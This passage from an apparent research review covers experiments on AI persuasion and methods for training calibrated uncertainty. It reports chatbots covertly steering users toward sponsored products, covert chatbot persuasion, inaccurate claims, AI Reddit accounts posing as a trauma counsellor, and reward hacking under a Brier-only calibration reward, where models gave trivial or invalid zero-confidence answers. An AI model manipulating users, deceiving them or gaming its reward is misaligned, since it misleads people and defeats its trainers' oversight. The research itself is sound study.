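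A chatbot can use hedges to persuade, by expressing doubt about the option it is steering people away from. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products and disparaged the alternatives. People were more likely to pick a sponsored product when the chatbot's hedging was more concentrated on the alternatives. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this is also a correlation. Still, it shows that a count of hedges means little without knowing what the hedges are about.

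### Experiments that change only the wording

To test whether confident wording persuades people, researchers have to vary how confident the same message sounds and randomly assign readers to a version. Wu and colleagues' *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* does this with 304 people in the United States. Participants rated 24 statements from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI message about each one. Half of the statements were factual claims and half were opinions taken from Reddit debates.

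Wu and colleagues had a language model write a plain message for each statement. They then told it to rewrite each message without changing the content, once with hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", and once with emphatic phrases such as "Undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say". They also varied the amount of detail. The short messages had one fact and one source, and the detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics.

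Plain messages shifted beliefs the most, by an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic messages and 10.6 for hedged ones. Both plain and emphatic messages were significantly more persuasive than hedged ones. Compared with hedged messages, plain messages also roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, while emphatic messages made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues did not test plain messages directly against emphatic ones, so it is less certain that emphasis makes a message less persuasive than that hedging does.

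People also moved away from the AI's position more often after reading a hedged message (23% of the time) than after reading any of the other versions (about 17.5% each). The hedges may have made people doubt the AI's knowledge. They were strongly worded, and some read oddly next to a source, as in "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016)". A milder word such as "probably" might have a smaller effect.

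These results reverse the pattern in Liu and colleagues' mediation analysis, where maximisers seemed to help and hedges made no difference. The randomised experiment deserves more weight here because it deliberately varied only the wording. Its results also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that people rely on plain answers about as often as emphatic ones. Wu and colleagues found that their model left out hedges by default, so its ordinary messages already had the advantage of unhedged wording.

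This doesn't show that missing hedges explain the models' advantage over people. People can leave out hedges too, and Wu and colleagues tested only messages from a model. Detail also mattered about as much as tone. More detailed messages increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points and more than doubled the odds of changing sides.

The experiment was also limited to single messages that participants couldn't question, while the quiz takers could ask Claude for its sources. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the results don't show how much a confident tone makes a false claim more persuasive. When the AI is right, a hedge that makes it less persuasive leaves people with less accurate beliefs.

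There is little other evidence on this question. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies that varied how confident an AI seemed, with an average of 151 participants. One of them varied the wording, comparing "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…". No published experiment seems to have randomised how sure a chatbot sounds throughout a conversation while keeping its claims the same.

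*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* randomly varied whether the AI wrote in a neutral or a more human-like style, and whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and neither change made a detectable difference to the size of the drop. The styles weren't designed to differ in certainty, however, so this is only indirect evidence about confident wording.

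When Costello and colleagues tested an AI that didn't use facts or arguments, it still told people that their conspiracy theory was false, but it changed their beliefs far less than an AI that did use them.

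## Whether the number of claims explains the persuasive advantage

The weak results for an AI that argued without facts don't show whether 30 facts work better than 10. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest experiments on this question. Several of the same researchers later tested the explanation more directly in the contest between AI and champion debaters.

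### What made models more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions on political issues. The researchers measured persuasion as in the debater contest, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

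Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of two open Llama models, but only 0.6 points on average for commercial models. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. Personalisation, which gave the model information such as the user's initial opinion and reasons, added 0.4 points.

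The prompt mattered more. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, and the most effective one told it to focus on facts and evidence. This information prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experience.

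The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

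These are still correlations between averages. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and prompting for evidence also changes how specific the arguments are and how often the model cites sources. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies. The estimate was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

### More claims and more false ones

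Across all the experiments, another model with web search judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

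The number of false claims rises faster than the error rate, because the total number of claims rises too. A conversation with GPT-4o contains about two false claims at 10 claims and 78% accuracy, and nine or ten at 25 claims and 62% accuracy.

The false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. That increase is small, so the test is weak. In the broader analysis, however, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

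Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. It would be 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, with 30% (about seven) inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% (about one) inaccurate in the average condition.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims explains the persuasive advantage, AI should beat even skilled people, because nobody can write as fast as a model. The later experiments tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Hackenburg and colleagues used six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave the models the information prompt for the contests over opinions.

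The human side also had a good deal of help. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were ordinary people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

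| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts, so their choice of approach does not explain the gap.

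### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The researchers also ran the AI under a handicap. They told it to write messages about as long as a debater's and made it wait about as long before sending them. The table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. (The debaters' deficit is larger here than in the previous table, which pools three experiments.)

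| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

Coaching made the debaters only about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, but restricting the AI removed its entire lead over them. The restricted AI's conversations were about as long as the unrestricted AI's, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with 6.5, so conversation length doesn't explain the loss.

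The handicap also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell most, by about 12 points out of 100 each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and people found the restricted AI more human-like. These results fit the idea that the unrestricted AI's advantage came mainly from information.

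Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

This is the best evidence for the claim-density explanation, but the handicap changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest whatever the reply contains. No group got long messages slowly or short messages quickly, so the effects of length and speed can't be separated.

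The second problem is that the restricted AI made far more claims than the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12. If losing two-thirds of its claims made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, the debaters should have been well behind the restricted AI, since they made fewer than half as many claims. Either each claim from a debater was more persuasive, or the AI's unrestricted length and speed helped it in some way other than by increasing the number of claims.

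### Fewer emphatic words than people

The same conversations are evidence against the idea that AI is more persuasive because its wording is more confident. The AI used fewer maximisers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, Claude used more maximisers than people did. Emphatic vocabulary therefore doesn't explain the AI's advantage in both settings, as a good explanation should.

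Confident wording is harder to separate from claim density when it takes the form of plain statements. "The bridge opened in 1931" contains no booster, but it is both a checkable claim and a confident assertion. An AI that makes 37 such claims therefore also sounds sure 37 times. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show some people the 37 claims with hedges and others the same claims without them. In the closest experiment, which Wu and colleagues ran with single messages, both leaving out hedges and adding detail made the AI more persuasive.

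Fluency matters to the claim-density explanation because making many claims helps only if the reader can follow them. A fluent model can immediately turn dozens of claims into readable paragraphs. At the pace in the table, a debater would need almost nine minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's. Smooth prose without this volume seems to give little advantage over good human writers, since the restricted AI presumably wrote as smoothly as before but was only as persuasive as the debaters. None of these experiments presented the same claims in both polished and clumsy prose, so they don't measure how much readability adds.

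### Why more claims need not mean a better case

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the overall effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Only the last of these would be a mistake in itself, because the number of claims depends partly on who is arguing. A model that can produce 37 claims for a policy can probably produce about as many against it. The other two can also mislead readers who can't spot false or one-sided claims.

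People in the debater experiments mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

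In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the AI that debunked it, and trusted AI more afterward. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their promotion of conspiracies.

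A person talking to an AI has little chance to check claims as they arrive, because looking up one claim might take a minute and the AI can make several more in its next reply. When a persuader makes only three claims, the reader has a much better chance to check each one.

### When fewer claims work as well

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. Its conversations with conspiracy believers shrank from 1,226 words to 588, and its claims fell from about 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that making fewer claims had weakened the effect.

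The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the 2025 experiments, making eight or nine fewer claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, which the researchers would probably have missed. But the estimate was a gain, and its plausible range included losses of only up to about 1.5 points. This is some evidence against a fixed gain per claim and fits better with diminishing returns, in which the 26th claim adds much less than the fifth.

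It may also matter that the AI, when it had to be brief, cut back mostly on building rapport and much less on factual rebuttal. The share of its claims that gave specific facts, such as the horizontal rod that held out the flag on the Moon, stayed about the same.

The version without facts contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Instead of evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for the people affected. The instruction removed sources, precision and reasoned argument along with the facts, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered most.

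Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence, regardless of how much is presented. Participants had already explained why they believed the theory, so the AI could answer those reasons directly. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. In a policy debate, the AI may not know the other person's concerns, so it may need to try more points before finding a convincing one. However, in the 2025 experiments the AI sometimes received people's written reasons for their views, and personalisation still added very little.

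### The same prompt with newer models

The information prompt works better for some models than for others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the prompt was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade.

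The average hides large differences between models. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people who took its side from 17 to 20 percentage points, but lowered GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate how prominently each conversation featured ten persuasion strategies. Named sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone their state representative, had the strongest association. Hedging and admitting trade-offs were associated with less persuasion. These are correlations too, and a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative only after the person has started to agree.

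This is a problem for the idea that more evidence makes any model more persuasive. It is weaker evidence against claim density as an explanation, because the rating scored the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5 and did not count claims. GPT-5 may have made many claims under both prompts, or may have presented them badly when the prompt asked for facts.

### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

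A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI talk to people in Britain about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation.

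The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted changes in their support for the petition (correlation 0.87), but not whether they signed it (−0.15). The second experiment found the same pattern across eight strategies, although eight is few for estimating a correlation.

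Information did affect behaviour. Facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, a large effect, though the smallest of the eight strategies. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Information therefore had no advantage over the other strategies for signing, although it was among the best for changing opinions.

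One reason may be that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. For someone who already agrees that nuclear weapons should be eliminated, a reminder to sign may matter more than another fact about them.

But AI's advantage over people does extend to some actions. In the last of the debater experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so it was also using information to persuade, though not to argue about an issue. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms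 they were asked about, including emotion and planning, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the facts caused the advantage. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much easier decision than making a regular donation.

### Months later

Most of the effect on opinions disappears with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater experiments, 2,782 people answered a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. Among them, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating some months later.

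Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, instant replies may leave people less time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, so if this explained AI's advantage, AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. At the follow-up, however, AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders had kept 5%. These remaining effects are so small that the comparison is too imprecise to rule the idea out.

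### The missing evidence outside experiments

If AI is so persuasive, its influence should be visible by now, since every political campaign can buy access to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such influence and concludes that success in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch defines persuasive ability broadly, including building relationships and attracting mass attention, and rates AI's ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

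Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives a likely reason for the gap. Experiments pay participants for their attention, while a campaign has to win it first. AI makes arguments almost free to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that, with this expense included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods.

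The most direct test is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

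Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects would be equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Other subjects would have been harder still, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

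Even the people who did get the arguments moved much less than those who had the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations. Lower claim density is a plausible reason, since the sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical quiet conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, which left less room for facts. The effect probably also faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the average effect was 0.099, although the researchers chose this comparison afterwards and it doesn't isolate the cause.

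Persuading more forcefully would also have drawbacks. Even the quiet version made people slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or at greater length would be easier to catch.

The experiment therefore resolves much of the objection. Highly persuasive conversations can still have little effect on the public because few people have them. The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence against small ones. A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election, but observers would struggle to trace it to a chatbot.

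In at least one case, AI persuaded people who had not signed up for a study. Linch describes an experiment by Zurich researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. But they also lied about who they were, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, so facts alone can't explain their success. The forum's users were also already willing to read a long argument, and campaigns usually lack such an audience.

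People who ask a chatbot a question are a similar audience. A user who asks whether a treatment works has already chosen the subject and will probably read the answer. The quiet persuader was limited by a lack of openings, which is much less of an obstacle for a chatbot that is simply wrong.

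## How models are trained to state their uncertainty

A chatbot's wrong answer does less harm if it comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach models to give this estimate, and it often makes their stated confidence less accurate. Since 2024, several research groups have developed training methods to correct this. Some reward the model for giving an accurate confidence percentage after its answer, while others change how certain the answer itself sounds.

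### A reward for accurate doubt

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1931 and then states how confident it is. Under right-or-wrong grading, the answer earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states 60%, 100% or 5% confidence, so training doesn't reward the model for reporting doubt.

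Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on the stated confidence as well. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The term after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. At 100% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At 60% confidence, a correct answer gets 0.84 and a wrong one gets −0.36. If the model has a 0.6 chance of being correct, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 when it states 60%, but only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 when it states 100%.

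For any chance p of being correct, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting this from p, the expected points for correctness, leaves

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is correct, whatever answer it gives. Its expected reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.09. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward did not favor stating the true probability, because it was highest for stating either 0% or 100%.

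### Why the penalty needs a limit

RLCR needs the point for a correct answer because a model rewarded only on the Brier score could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained for accuracy. It soon gave only empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR the same strategy earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer that might be correct.

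If log-loss replaces the Brier score, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, even when correct answers earn a point. Log-loss is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model states that confidence, it earns an expected 0.6 for correctness and loses an expected 0.67 in log-loss, for a total of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving more points for correct answers lowers that threshold but never removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty avoids the problem, as long as correct answers earn enough points.

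They also showed the failure in practice with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer at 0% confidence. When trained with the log-loss reward, it soon gave the invalid answer nearly every time. With the Brier reward, it kept guessing, got 34% right and was well calibrated. On ordinary factual questions, however, the log-loss version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% compared with 62.1%), so the danger seems to depend on how hard the questions are.

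### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues started with the base model Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question. The eight included both useful paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

The model wrote 32 responses to each question. Each had to contain the model's reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program compared the answer with the key and calculated the reward. Training then made responses with above-average rewards more likely. The table compares the result with right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

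| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | ECE, unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 50% after right-or-wrong training and 69% after RLCR, so RLCR did more than lower the model's confidence by the same amount on every answer.

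The model improved on unfamiliar tests, but an ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The near-perfect HotpotQA result may not be typical. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3 8B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 after right-or-wrong training.

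Most of the improvement in calibration came from RLCR's reward rather than from the model analysing its uncertainty. When a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards was told to do this analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gave 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to penalising errors with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The simpler reward left the ECE at 0.31, probably because the model learns only whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below 50%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers had to prompt this model for percentages it had never learned to give.

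A better reward doesn't give the model new facts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a simplified version of this kind of training, which multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Under RLCR, right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give right answers that it already gives some of the time, but the probability of an answer it never gives stays at zero.

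Models trained with RLCR also give only one answer, which may not be enough when several are plausible. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, their model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Its lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

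### ConfTuner and RL-ARC

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, keep the Brier score but do without reinforcement learning. RLCR learns from whichever confidence the model happens to state. ConfTuner instead reads the probability that the model gives to every whole number from 0 to 100 as its next token. If wᵢ is the probability of stating i%, the loss is

Σ wᵢ × (c − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to state 90% or 20%. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.425. If the model were certain to state 20%, the loss would be 0.04. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being correct. The loss applies only to the confidence number, so it neither rewards right answers nor directly encourages deliberately wrong ones.

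On HotpotQA, ConfTuner lowered the ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains were smaller on four unfamiliar tests, where the average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps RLCR's reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. If a is the model's confidence in its answer and r its confidence in its reasoning, the reward falls by an extra λ₁(a − r)² when the answer is right and λ₂r² when it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the researchers choose. The extra penalty for a right answer is therefore larger when the model states high confidence in the answer but low confidence in the reasoning.

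The table compares the methods after training on mathematics problems. The familiar tests are also mathematical, and the unfamiliar ones cover factual questions and other kinds of reasoning.

| Model and training | Accuracy, familiar tests | ECE, familiar tests | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | ECE, unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
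| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, right-or-wrong | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by seven points. This is consistent with the proof that RLCR's reward favours the most accurate answer, because the proof concerns only the best possible behaviour under the reward, which training may not reach.

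RL-ARC did better than RLCR on both accuracy and calibration, but part of the gain may come from a bias towards caution. Its extra terms stop the reward from being a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and both weights are 0.5, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 54%. Lowering the confidence of a model that is usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions will make it look better calibrated. The results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this explanation. On unfamiliar tests, models trained with either method gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 54% of the time, so RL-ARC was no better than RLCR at telling the two apart.

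### Hedges that match the model's own answers

All three methods express uncertainty as a percentage, but most users read ordinary sentences. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express uncertainty in words. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning (FUT), needs no answer key.

The researchers had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They converted that share into a phrase using research on how people interpret expressions of uncertainty, so a share between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely" and one above 0.90 became "certain". Another model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the rewritten answers. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the tuned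 model replied that it was very likely Woody Allen.

Eikema and colleagues used the same kind of faithfulness score as Gani and colleagues. They averaged it across different levels of internal confidence, so that 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.52 before FUT, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after FUT. It did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

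The wording can be very odd, though. On the main test, the tuned model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. When it was asked who directed *Two of Us*, one version of its answer was that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell did. This is faithful, because the model rarely named Michell when it answered the question again, but "I don't know" would be much more useful.

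If all ten answers name the same wrong director, FUT trains the model to present that answer as certain. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that accuracy should be addressed in earlier training.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tried to get faithful wording without any training. It first tested 16 models on ten sets of questions with no special instructions. Their average faithfulness scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly because they sounded sure of everything. It then used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write new standing instructions. The most effective kind described the assistant as unusually good at judging its own knowledge and gave examples of hedged language.

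On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 with these instructions and 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty. Across all tests, the largest relative improvement was 61%. Liu, Yona and colleagues credit the description of self-knowledge, but the examples alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score to between 0.68 and 0.69, so most of the gain came from showing the model how to hedge.

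Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. That is encouraging for developers who worry that users dislike caveats, but it doesn't show that the judges ended up with more accurate beliefs. The method may work less well for reasoning models, since Gani and colleagues found that prompting these models for more faithful wording made almost no difference on average.

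### Rewards that depend on the reader

A model can choose a hedge that matches its internal confidence and still mislead readers, because people interpret words such as "possible" very differently. Two methods from 2024 address this by basing the reward on what a reader concludes.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a text as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. Suppose doctors read a chatbot's notes about their patients and then estimate the chance of each possible diagnosis. If the diagnoses they consider 60% likely turn out to be right 60% of the time, the notes are calibrated, whatever wording they use for doubt.

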